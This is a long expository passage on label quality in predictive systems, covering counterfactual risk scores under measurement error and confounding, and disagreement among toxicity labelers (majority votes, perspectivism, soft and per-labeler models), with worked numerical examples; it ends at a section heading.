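Their example is the health-cost tool that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. Using the synthetic version of those patient records, Guerdan and colleagues counted a patient as needy if the number of active chronic conditions was above a cutoff, and as costly if spending was above a matching cutoff. They set both at the 55th percentile, the hospital's threshold for considering a patient for its care programme. They then measured how often high cost gave the wrong answer about need:

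| Patients | Number | False positives (α) | False negatives (β) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not enrolled in the programme | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Suppose the true rate of need is 30% in both groups. Among enrolled patients, the share with high costs would be 0.87 × 0.30 + 0.64 × 0.70, or about 71%. Among patients who weren't enrolled, it would be 0.61 × 0.30 + 0.37 × 0.70, or about 44%, even though the two groups are equally needy.

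The re-analysis shows that the error rates differ, but not that enrolment caused the difference. Enrolled patients may see doctors more often and therefore cost more at any level of illness, which would fit the figures. But as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge, the hospital didn't enrol patients at random. It chose them partly by predicted cost, so they might have cost more than equally ill patients even if the programme had no effect. The re-analysis also gives little reason to doubt the original audit's finding about race, because only about 1% of patients were enrolled and Obermeyer and colleagues found no sign that the programme's effects differed by race.

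Anyone who knows the error rates can turn the equation round:

true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the enrolled patients, this gives (0.709 − 0.64) / 0.23 = 0.30, which is correct. But if an analyst used the error rates for all patients together, 0.37 and 0.38, the answer would be (0.709 − 0.37) / 0.25, or 136%, which is impossible. Even with the right error rates, an error of one percentage point in the recorded rate becomes an error of more than four points in the estimate, because it is divided by 0.23.

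### Correcting both problems together

Guerdan and colleagues build a correction for both problems into the training of the model. To predict outcomes without help, it works as follows:

1. Estimate α and β for people who got no help.
2. Estimate each person's chance of getting no help, given the recorded features.
3. Train on the people who got no help, giving more weight to those whose features made help likely, so that together they resemble the whole population.
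4. Replace the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with one that allows for recording errors.

If ℓ₁ is the usual penalty when the true label is 1 and ℓ₀ the penalty when it is 0, the new penalty for a person recorded as 1 is

[(1 − α)·ℓ₁ − β·ℓ₀] / (1 − α − β)

For a person recorded as 0, ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ swap places, as do α and β. Any single penalty may be too high or too low, but its average over the possible recording errors equals the penalty for the true label.

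The first step is the difficult one, because the records don't contain the true outcome. The method needs two outside facts, called anchors. These can be a type of person known to have no risk, a type certain to have the outcome, or the true rate in the whole population. For example, suppose doctors are sure that a certain type of unenrolled patient has no need, and 37% of those patients have high costs. Then α is 0.37. If a survey also shows that 30% of all patients are in need, and 44.2% would have high costs without the programme, the equation gives a β of 0.39.

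The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 60,000 cases and five combinations of error rates, from 40% false negatives and no false positives to the reverse. They measured how often each model correctly predicted the true outcome without help:

| What the model corrects for | Accuracy across the five combinations |
| --- | --- |
| Neither problem | 47% to 56% |
| Measurement error only (trained on true outcomes) | 60% to 62% |
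| Past help only | 51% to 75% |
| Both, with known error rates | 73% to 75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 65% to 69% |
| Nothing to correct (trained on true outcomes without help) | 77% |

The model that corrected only for measurement error had perfect labels, but it learned a mixture of outcomes with and without help, and more data didn't improve it. The model that corrected only for past help did well when false positives and false negatives were equally common, because these errors don't change whether a risk is above or below 50%. It did worst with 40% false negatives and no false positives. A true risk of 80% then appears as 48%, so the model predicts that the outcome won't happen.

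The joint correction worked much less well when the researchers had to estimate the error rates. In two of the five combinations, it did worse than correcting only for past help. A second experiment, based on a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, showed why. The researchers added recording errors to the data and tried different pairs of anchors. The method did poorly whenever it relied on the assumption that some type of person was certain to be diagnosed with a chronic condition, because the highest predicted risk was only about 85%. With perfect records, that assumption would imply that doctors had missed 15% of cases. The researchers could spot the mistake because they had the true labels, which a hospital using the method would not have.

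The method also assumes that error rates depend only on whether someone got help, but in the health-cost data they also depend on race. Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their correction with existing methods that allow for different error rates in each group, but this would require more outside facts.

### What the helpers knew

Both methods assume no hidden confounders, which is doubtful when people choose whom to help. Suppose tutors can tell from a conversation which students are close to leaving. In the first group, the 80 students they support have a 55% risk without support, and the other 20 have a 30% risk. The overall risk is still 50%. But a counterfactual model trained on the 20 unsupported students predicts 30%, so the second group, at 35%, again wrongly looks needier. The doubly robust test wouldn't reveal this because it relies on the same 20 students.

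Coston and colleagues thought exchangeability might be reasonable for the hotline, because the records held most of the information workers used to decide. But Liu and colleagues, writing more generally in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, say that hidden confounders are likely when people make the decisions, and that records of features, decisions and outcomes can't show whether there are any.

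One response is to ask how strong a hidden confounder could be. Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, do this for services such as housing for homeless people, where a caseworker may learn about domestic violence in conversation and never record it. They limit the confounding with a number Γ (gamma):

1/Γ ≤ (odds of no help, given the recorded features) / (true odds of no help) ≤ Γ

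Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first group of students, the recorded odds of no support are 20/80, or 0.25. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, a student's true odds lie between 0.125 and 0.5, so the chance of no support is between one in nine and one in three. Each unsupported student therefore stands for between three and nine students, instead of five.

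Six of the 20 unsupported students dropped out. If each of them stands for nine students, the group's risk without support is 54%. If each stands for three, it is 18%. This range includes the true figure of 50% but also includes 35%, so the college can't tell which group is needier.

Edmonds and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that decision-makers used their extra knowledge, on average, to help people at higher risk. In the example, this raises the bottom of the range from 18% to 30%, but that still doesn't determine the order. The assumption would be wrong if tutors had favoured students they liked. The researchers say it can be dropped or reversed.

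Their method finds the scoring rule that fits best under the least favourable weights allowed, rather than reporting a range. It also requires the weighted sample to resemble the whole population in its recorded features. They tested the method on 15 public datasets, to which they added made-up decisions that depended partly on the outcome. At best, the method's calibration error was 28.9% lower than that of a doubly robust method and 9.8% lower than that of an earlier robust method.

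With the strongest confounding, the cautious method reduced the average calibration error from 0.235 to 0.167, but a model given the outcome each person would have had without help achieved 0.050. With no hidden confounding, the cautious method did worse than ordinary weighting, with an error of at least 0.074 compared with 0.061. An agency can't determine Γ from the data, so it has to judge how much its caseworkers knew.

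Other researchers prefer to report the uncertainty. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends publishing a range for each predicted risk and each measure of a model's performance, using limits on confounding drawn from knowledge of the field. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) similarly puts bounds on how patients would fare on average if doctors treated everyone according to a medical risk score. A hospital could compare these bounds with the results of its usual care.

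### Randomizing the help, or the score

A trial can avoid the problem of hidden confounders. If a college has 80 places in a support programme for 100 similar students and draws lots, the 20 who miss out differ from the others only by chance, so their dropout rate is a fair estimate of Y(0). Comparing them with the 80 also shows how much the support helps, which a counterfactual risk model doesn't estimate.

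That matters because the people at highest risk aren't always the ones who gain most, as with care programmes for patients. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to use employment and training services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. Predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. An agency may still have moral reasons to put the worst-off first, but it should know how much less the services would help overall as a result. In the college example, nobody in the second group has ever had support, so the records alone can't be used to estimate how much it would help them.

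Trials are expensive, and randomly withholding an investigation from a child who may be in danger would be hard to defend. Researchers can instead randomize whether workers see the score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, did this with 4,681 children reported to child protection in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams deciding whom to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20, and they did so in at least 73% of cases.

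The researchers used hospital records to measure harm because these don't depend on whether the agency chose to investigate. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families overall. Gaps in harm between groups also seemed to shrink, but those estimates weren't statistically significant, and only about 4% of the children were Black.

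This tool had a poor label by Coston and colleagues' reasoning, because it predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years, and removal depends on the agency's own decisions. The score may have helped anyway because the workers didn't simply follow it. Investigations didn't increase for children with high scores, and notes from the meetings suggest that teams spent more time on information the score left out, such as recent changes in the family.

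Results from courts are less encouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomized trial of a pretrial risk score. The trial measured the accuracy of decisions by what defendants would do under a baseline decision. Seeing the score didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. *Man and machine* concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

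## Labeling toxicity: what people are asked and who answers

Toxic comments have no equivalent of the court records that show whether a defendant returned to court. A company that wants software to find toxic comments pays people to judge examples and uses their answers as labels. The labels depend on what the company asks and whom it asks.

Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's sister company Jigsaw, gave a score of 90% to the greeting "Wussup" followed by the n-word, spelled with a final "a", and 7% to "What's up, bro!". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) note in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, understand the first greeting as harmless. Perspective also gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", where "his ass" means "him", and 6% to "I saw him yesterday". The people who labeled Perspective's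 training data saw only the text of each comment.

### One greeting, several possible labels

Labelers usually work from a written definition or question, which differs between studies. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a rule for an imaginary discussion forum, based on real forum guidelines. It bans any comment that is negative about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics, that threatens someone, or that uses obscene language. Anyone who considers the n-word obscene has to reject a friendly greeting that contains it. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) instead asked labelers whether a post would be toxic to the group it targets. By that definition the greeting is acceptable if Black readers take it as friendly, so the same words can get opposite labels in the two studies without any labeler making a mistake.

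The greeting's meaning also depends on its author. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed, or use with pride or affection. For each post, labelers said whether they would want it reported as hate speech if the author belonged to the community, and if the author didn't. For the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to labelers' judgements of posts by outsiders. The average difference between the score and the share of labelers who wanted the post reported was 0.14 if the author wasn't Black and 0.42 if the author was.

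Only six people labeled the n-word posts, and they barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.17 for posts by Black authors and −0.06 for posts by others.

In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues tested whether a hint about the author changes the label. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets from each of three sets of labelers. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the remaining set had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The shares who answered "yes" for tweets in African American English were:

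| What labelers saw | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Asking whether a tweet could offend "anyone" rather than "you" changed the answers more than either hint did. Both hints made labelers less likely to think that a tweet could offend anyone, but only the hint about race clearly changed whether it offended them personally. The researchers acknowledge that some labelers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the labelers were White.

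Showing the conversation around a post can change its label from non-toxic to toxic or the reverse. Suvarna and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write a comment before each post and a reply after it. With this context, labels tended to change to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and to non-toxic for posts about the other five groups. GPT-4o wrote one harmful and one benign conversation for each post, so the direction of these changes may partly reflect how convincing each kind of conversation was.

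Researchers then have to turn ratings into labels. Suvarna and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5 and counted scores above 3 as toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) counts any answer above the lowest as toxic. If six labelers rate the greeting 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4, one rating counts as toxic under the first cutoff and five do under the second.

Labelers may also have little time. Balagopalan and colleagues paid $5,616 for 120,000 judgements of 2,000 comments (20 judgements per comment under each of three sets of instructions), or about 4.7 cents per judgement. At their target pay of at least $12 an hour, that covers at most 14 seconds to read a comment and answer three or four questions. Chance and colleagues gave each labeler a $45 gift card for 100 posts, or 45 cents a post, and about two weeks to finish. Neither team tested whether pay or deadlines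 affect the labels.

### Is the feature there, or is the rule broken?

A platform that bans obscene language can ask labelers whether a comment is obscene, or it can show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Balagopalan and colleagues found that the answers to these two questions differ, although they ought to match.

They invented four rules, each of which an item breaks if it has any of three features:

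| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when asked about features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothes in an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
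| Forum comments | Negative about sensitive characteristics; threatening; obscene | Under 8 points |

Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments from existing datasets. For each item, 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three features. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The table's last column shows how much higher the average share of "violation" labels was when people answered only about features.

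Combining three answers could produce some of this gap. If labelers wrongly report each feature 3% of the time, about 9% of harmless items will look like violations, because one mistaken "yes" is enough. But combining answers can't explain why labelers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging the rule.

People who saw the rule also knew why they were being asked, so the researchers asked another group about the features while mentioning the purpose, for example that comments should be respectful. This group's answers still differed from direct judgements of whether the rule was broken.

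The evidence is weakest for comments. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different labels under the two sets of instructions, and a test at the 5% level can flag that many by chance. For meals, the figure was 37.8%. Across all 2,000 comments, though, the average difference between the two sets of labels is too consistent to be due to chance.

The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgements of the rule as the right answer. In all four settings, the models trained on feature labels wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on direct judgements. They lost about as much accuracy as models lose from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it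 by 2.1%. But results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some tests found no significant difference.

In a preliminary analysis of comments that mentioned men or women, the model trained on features predicted violations 13 to 15 points more often than the other model, a larger gap than in the labels themselves. A small rise in the share of labelers who say "yes" can push many borderline comments over the cutoff.

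This matters when software enforces a rule, because someone can lose a post or an account over a wrong "yes". Suppose 12 of 20 labelers say the greeting contains obscene language, but only 9 of 20 say it breaks the forum's rule. A platform that follows the majority will delete the greeting if it asked about the language and keep it if it asked about the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, but not when they are only describing what they see. They list Perspective among the tools that use labels describing features to apply rules against toxic content.

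A platform might still prefer to ask about features, because labelers who judge the rule directly may be more lenient towards people like themselves. Prejudice can't explain the gap for meals or dogs, but it could affect who gets the benefit of the doubt in comments. The researchers accept that which order of judgement is correct is an open question. A platform can at least test its model on direct judgements of its own rule before it deletes anything.

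### Whose judgement the labels contain

Sap and colleagues found that labels were correlated with dialect in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. A tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. They then trained a model on each collection. The model trained on the smaller one wrongly classified 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. For "abusive" in the larger collection, the figures were 26% and 4.5%. Both models also missed a larger share of problem tweets in white-aligned English than in African American English.

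These error rates may understate the problem because, as with the X-ray grades, the test labels came from the same source as the training labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same kind of bias in all five Twitter datasets it examined.

A later experiment did not support the idea that White labelers were the cause. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Black and White labelers did not differ clearly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (their average ratings were 0.14 standard deviations apart). People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate these posts as racist (correlation 0.09). A second study, with 173 labelers and 571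 posts, found that conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. The gap was largest for posts containing the reclaimed form of the n-word.

Beliefs mattered much more for posts that were hostile to Black people:

| Labeler's characteristic | Relation to rating a post as offensive |
| --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
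| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 |
| Being Black rather than White | d = 0.30 |

Squaring the correlation between two variables gives the share of the variation in one that is associated with the other. Racist beliefs therefore account for about 26% of the variation between labelers in their average ratings of these posts. The difference between Black and White labelers (d = 0.30) accounts for about 1%, and would account for about 2% if the groups had been equally large.

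The 26% is less surprising given that the scale partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and that one of the five posts said anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. The result matters because a company that hires such people will get labels that reflect their beliefs.

Recent studies have looked at more groups. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 Americans to rate posts. Three members of the group a post targeted and three outsiders rated each one. Members and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of posts, with outsiders more often choosing "toxic". Outsiders tended to see more harm than members did in posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, but less in posts about Asians.

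Much of the 27.5% could be due to chance. If every rater, regardless of group, has a 70% chance of calling a post toxic, two panels of three people will reach different majorities 34% of the time. Better evidence of group differences is that several groups' ratings differed in a consistent direction.

### How much identity explains

Groups of labelers can differ greatly even when demographics explain little of the overall variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed labels of sexism in tweets. The odds that a Black labeler called a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White labeler, and the odds for a Latino labeler were about half those for a White labeler. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels, and demographics and all other factors accounted for the remaining 8%.

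The two figures are compatible if most tweets are clear cases. When a White labeler has a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an odds ratio of 5.5 gives a Black labeler an 85% chance. When the White labeler's chance is 1%, the Black labeler's is only about 5%. Still, 92% may be too high, because the majority of men and the majority of women agreed on only 74% of labels.

*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analyzed four datasets of harmful language more carefully. Its statistical model gives each labeler and each comment a separate baseline. In one dataset, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, about 50 each. Without a separate baseline for each labeler, 50 ratings from one strict woman would count as 50 independent pieces of evidence that women are strict.

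In two of the datasets, one about offensiveness and the other about hate speech, no characteristic of the labelers had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. Hateful words raised older labelers' ratings more than younger labelers' ratings. Among liberals, older people gave higher hate-speech ratings than younger people, but among conservatives they gave lower ones. In another dataset, women seemed to give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

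Some of these patterns are unstable. When the researchers split one dataset's labelers into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method also pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so an effect may exist even where they found no clear one.

In the remaining dataset, the best predictors were whether labelers were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they wanted it removed. Maurer and colleagues take this as a reason to collect such attitudes. But wanting a comment removed is close to calling it toxic, so that predictor explains little about why people disagree.

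*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion by focusing on comments that split labelers into opposing camps. It links these splits to gender, and to ethnicity in all but one dataset. Both results can be right if identity changes the labels of only a minority of comments. The average effect is then small, but a platform will make most of its contested decisions about those comments.

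Hiring labelers from the targeted group doesn't settle those decisions. The six people who judged posts with the n-word all belonged to a community that has reclaimed it, and they still disagreed. This small sample was recruited through AI research networks, so a broader group might disagree even more.

Outsiders often can't check who labeled a dataset. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about their labelers' demographics. *ToxiREX* (2026), a toxicity dataset in six languages, describes its labelers. All 17 were students or staff, and eight were studying for a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence. Of the 16 who described their experience with toxic language, 11 said they had never been a target of it.

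### What a single label contains

A label of "toxic" might reflect the comment, the labeler's general strictness, a personal view of that comment, or tiredness. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a form of measurement and separate these influences. In its simplest form, for numerical ratings, their framework is

Y = μ + δ + β + ρ + σ

- Y is one rating by one person on one occasion.
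- μ is the comment's meaning as people in general understand it.
- δ is this labeler's own stable reading of this comment.
- β is an error that the comment itself causes, for example because its sarcasm is hard to detect.
- ρ is the labeler's usual tendency, such as being strict.
- σ is passing noise, such as tiredness or distraction.

For yes-or-no labels, the sum determines the probability of each answer.

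Repeated labels make it possible to estimate most of these parts. Suppose Dana and Eli each rate two comments for toxicity from 0 to 10, and rate them again a month later:

| Labeler | An insult | A reclaimed slur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana | 7, then 9 | 6, then 8 |
| Eli | 5, then 7 | 0, then 2 |

The overall average is 5.5. The slur averages 4, which is 1.5 below that, and Dana averages 7.5, which is 2 above it. If nothing else mattered, Dana would give the slur 5.5 − 1.5 + 2 = 6. Dana's two ratings of it average 7, so Dana has a particular objection to this comment, worth 1 point. The first rating was 1 point below Dana's own average, which is passing noise. Dana's first rating of the slur therefore breaks down as

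6 = 5.5 − 1.5 + 2 + 1 − 1

Estimating each part requires a different kind of repetition. Dana's strictness is detectable because Dana and Eli rated several of the same comments. Dana's particular objection to the slur is detectable only because Dana rated it twice. If each person had rated it once, nobody could tell a settled opinion from the effect of a bad day. In practice, estimates this detailed need many more people and comments.

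Repeating the labeling can't separate μ from β, because both are fixed for a given comment. If every labeler misses the same joke, their average will be wrong no matter how many times they label it, just as more records couldn't correct the missing diagnoses in the illness example. Finding that error requires outside information, such as an explanation from the person who wrote the comment.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a less contentious task. Four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether their own and one another's explanations made sense.

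The results depended on what counted as an error. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, sentence pairs differed in difficulty more than labelers differed in accuracy, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. The pattern reversed when an error meant that a labeler later rejected their own explanation, with standard deviations of 0.05 for sentence pairs and 1.19 for labelers. Ambiguous pairs produced more departures from the consensus but fewer rejected explanations. The researchers concluded that much of the disagreement came from stable differences in how people read the sentences.

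That conclusion rests on only four labelers, and the study didn't truly repeat the labeling. For the consensus analysis, the researchers instead scored each label in two ways, with and without the later verdict on its explanation, and treated the scores as two measurements, so their estimate of passing noise is doubtful. They say that few datasets have the repeated judgements a full analysis needs, and they haven't yet tried the framework on toxicity.

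Knowing why labelers disagree helps in deciding what to do about it. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of political images, Sirotkina (2026) separates disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement tied to labelers' identities. Clearer categories or instructions can help when people misunderstand the task, but they won't make people with different politics see a protest the same way. Sirotkina adds that many cases involve both kinds of disagreement.

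Chew and colleagues point out that two labelers may agree consistently because they share an outlook or because they learned from the same training examples. Statistics alone may not distinguish these explanations, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask the labelers. Chance and colleagues did so about a post that mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which two labelers had given opposite labels for context. One had taken it as a reference to Beyoncé, and the other had thought it was nonsense.

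## What to do when labelers disagree

Missing a reference, as with "a lemonade moment", is only one reason why labelers disagree, and other causes call for other responses.

### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slips | A tired labeler clicks the wrong button | Ask again, or take a majority vote |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody has said whether a painting of a bird counts as a bird | Rewrite the instructions |
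| Ambiguous items | A comment could be sincere or sarcastic | Show more context, or record both readings |
| Unequal knowledge | Only some labelers recognise a coded insult | Inform the others, or give more weight to those who know |
| Different values | Labelers agree on what a joke means but not on whether it is acceptable | Decide whose view should count |

People often disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on labeler disagreement, cites research in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one person rated images by how much cloud hid the view, then rated 232 of them again three months later and gave 54% of those a different label. But of the 161 images that got a visibility rating both times, 89% stayed in the same group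 when the ratings were reduced to good or poor, so using fewer categories would have removed much of the inconsistency.

Labelers can disagree for reasons other than their values. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, studied a task in which people choose a linking word, such as "because", to join two sentences. In one passage, a man lowers a car window and heavy rain is falling. One labeler thought he did so despite the rain, and another thought the two events simply happened at once. The researchers examined 300 labels from three people and judged that 31% differed from the others because the passage was ambiguous, 15% because it was hard to process, 11% because of errors and 8% because of the task's design. The remaining 35% matched at least one other label.

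For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited nine people to label YouTube comments for sexism, three for each of three Arabic dialects. On average, they correctly labeled 98.3% of the comments that had clear answers, and they repeated their own earlier label for 93.4% of the comments they saw again. Yet the three labelers for each dialect disagreed on 34.1% of comments overall. If the labelers' inconsistencies were random slips, about 3.4% of labels would be slips, enough to cause disagreement on about 10% of the comments they would otherwise agree on. Most of the disagreements must have another cause, such as different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. One Moroccan labeler called 33% of comments sexist, and another called 55% of the same comments sexist.

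These checks also catch careless workers without removing people for holding unusual views. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing self-consistency for this reason. It also recommends limiting how many items each person labels, so that a few prolific workers don't dominate a dataset.

### What a majority vote does

Suppose 30% of people find a comment toxic, and a platform draws labelers at random and takes a majority vote. With n labelers, where n is odd, the chance that the comment gets the label "toxic" is

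P(toxic) = Σ C(n, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

| Labelers | Chance of the label "toxic" | Chance that two such panels disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 42% |
| 3 | 22% | 34% |
| 5 | 16% | 27% |
| 15 | 5% | 10% |

As the panel grows, the minority's view almost disappears from the labels. Whether that is good depends on why people disagree. If the comment is harmless and 30% of labelers misread it, a panel of 15 labels it correctly 95% of the time, compared with 70% for one person. But if the 30% are the people the comment insults, a larger panel makes the platform more likely to ignore them.

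Small panels can also treat similar comments differently, as the table's last column suggests. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives an example in which a majority vote labels one sentence as hate speech but not another with similar content.

Majority labels can also make software look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task in which a classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual people. The study warns that this agreement doesn't make the models' labels more accurate, because a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

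### One label or several?

One reason to settle on a single label is that a moderator must either delete a comment or leave it up. Users also need consistent treatment, because they can't follow a rule that changes depending on who labels the comment. And some answers are wrong. A labeler who sincerely mistakes a news report about a threat for a threat has still misread it.

In medicine, lay labelers may be unable to judge at all. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes a project to find errors in medical text, where medical experts and fact-checkers reviewed labels from a first round. The first-round labelers mostly chose "no error" and agreed with one another when they did. Since errors were rare, that agreement is weak evidence that they could spot one. Experts disagree too, so the project had two reviewers check some of the passages.

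Perspectivism is the view that builders should keep and model disagreement among labelers instead of removing it as error. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues defend it by distinguishing statistical bias from prejudice. If a builder treats the average label as the truth, any labeler far from the average is statistically biased by definition. But that labeler may belong to the community a comment is about and understand the comment better than the other labelers, in which case the average label may reflect prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that majority labels agree more with White labelers than with others.

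In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) give two reasons for listening to the people a comment targets: they suffer the harm, and they usually have the most relevant experience. The first reason holds even when they know no more than anyone else, but it supports giving them a greater say rather than treating their answers as fact.

The linguist Mathieu Valette, by contrast, argues in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024) that perspectivism confuses sincerity with truth and does nothing about labelers' working conditions. The work is repetitive, badly paid and sometimes distressing, so variation in the labels may reflect exhaustion rather than perspective. He would rather people judge larger units, for example by collecting all the posts of a habitual hater instead of picking out the explicitly hateful ones.

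Valette is right that preserving disagreement doesn't make a dataset full of tired labelers' guesses valuable. He also complains that perspectivism makes discrimination measurable without fighting it. That is partly fair, but measurement can come before action, as it did when the audit of the health-cost tool led its developer to try a different label.

A platform could avoid some of the conflict by letting each reader choose a filter. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide when personalization is appropriate, since it could feed people misinformation they already believe. The platform would also still have to decide whether to suspend the comment's author.

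### Ways to use conflicting labels

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is a soft label, which records the share of labelers who chose each answer. If two of three people call a comment sexist, the model trains on 2/3 instead of 1. A common penalty for a prediction p when the share is s is

−[s · ln(p) + (1 − s) · ln(1 − p)]

which is smallest when p equals s. The model learns how much people disagree, but not who disagrees.

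Weighting by expertise assumes that there is one right answer and that some people are better at finding it. An influential method of this kind, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each labeler's error rates and the right answers together. In a simple version with two equally likely answers and independent labelers, someone who is right with probability a gets a vote worth

weight = ln(a / (1 − a))

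When votes are weighted by reliability, a labeler who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% labeler outvotes five 60% labelers. Without known answers, the method has to estimate reliability from how labelers agree with one another, which can make a well-informed minority look incompetent.

Per-labeler models predict what each person would say. In the version that *Dealing with Disagreements* describes, all labelers share the part of the model that reads the text, and each has a separate output. Training minimises

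Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(fⱼ(xᵢ), yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is labeler j's answer for comment i, fⱼ is the model's prediction for that person, and the sum covers only the comments each person labeled. This preserves a strict labeler's strictness from one comment to the next. The approach matched or beat standard models on seven subjective tasks.

Giving a model a separate output for each labeler becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. Other models describe each labeler with a short list of numbers, which are similar for people with similar labeling habits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups people who tend to agree and trains the model on the groups. It reports better results than majority labels or individual models, with less computation.

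Gordon and colleagues use per-labeler predictions to simulate a jury. The platform's operators decide, for example, that six of twelve seats should go to women and three to Black jurors. The program draws labelers who fit those requirements, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein give more weight to labelers who have more at stake, without asking anyone to choose a jury for each comment. One model predicts which group a comment targets, and another predicts how labelers from that group would rate it. The platform can then see whether those labelers are likely to disagree with the majority.

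### One comment under six rules

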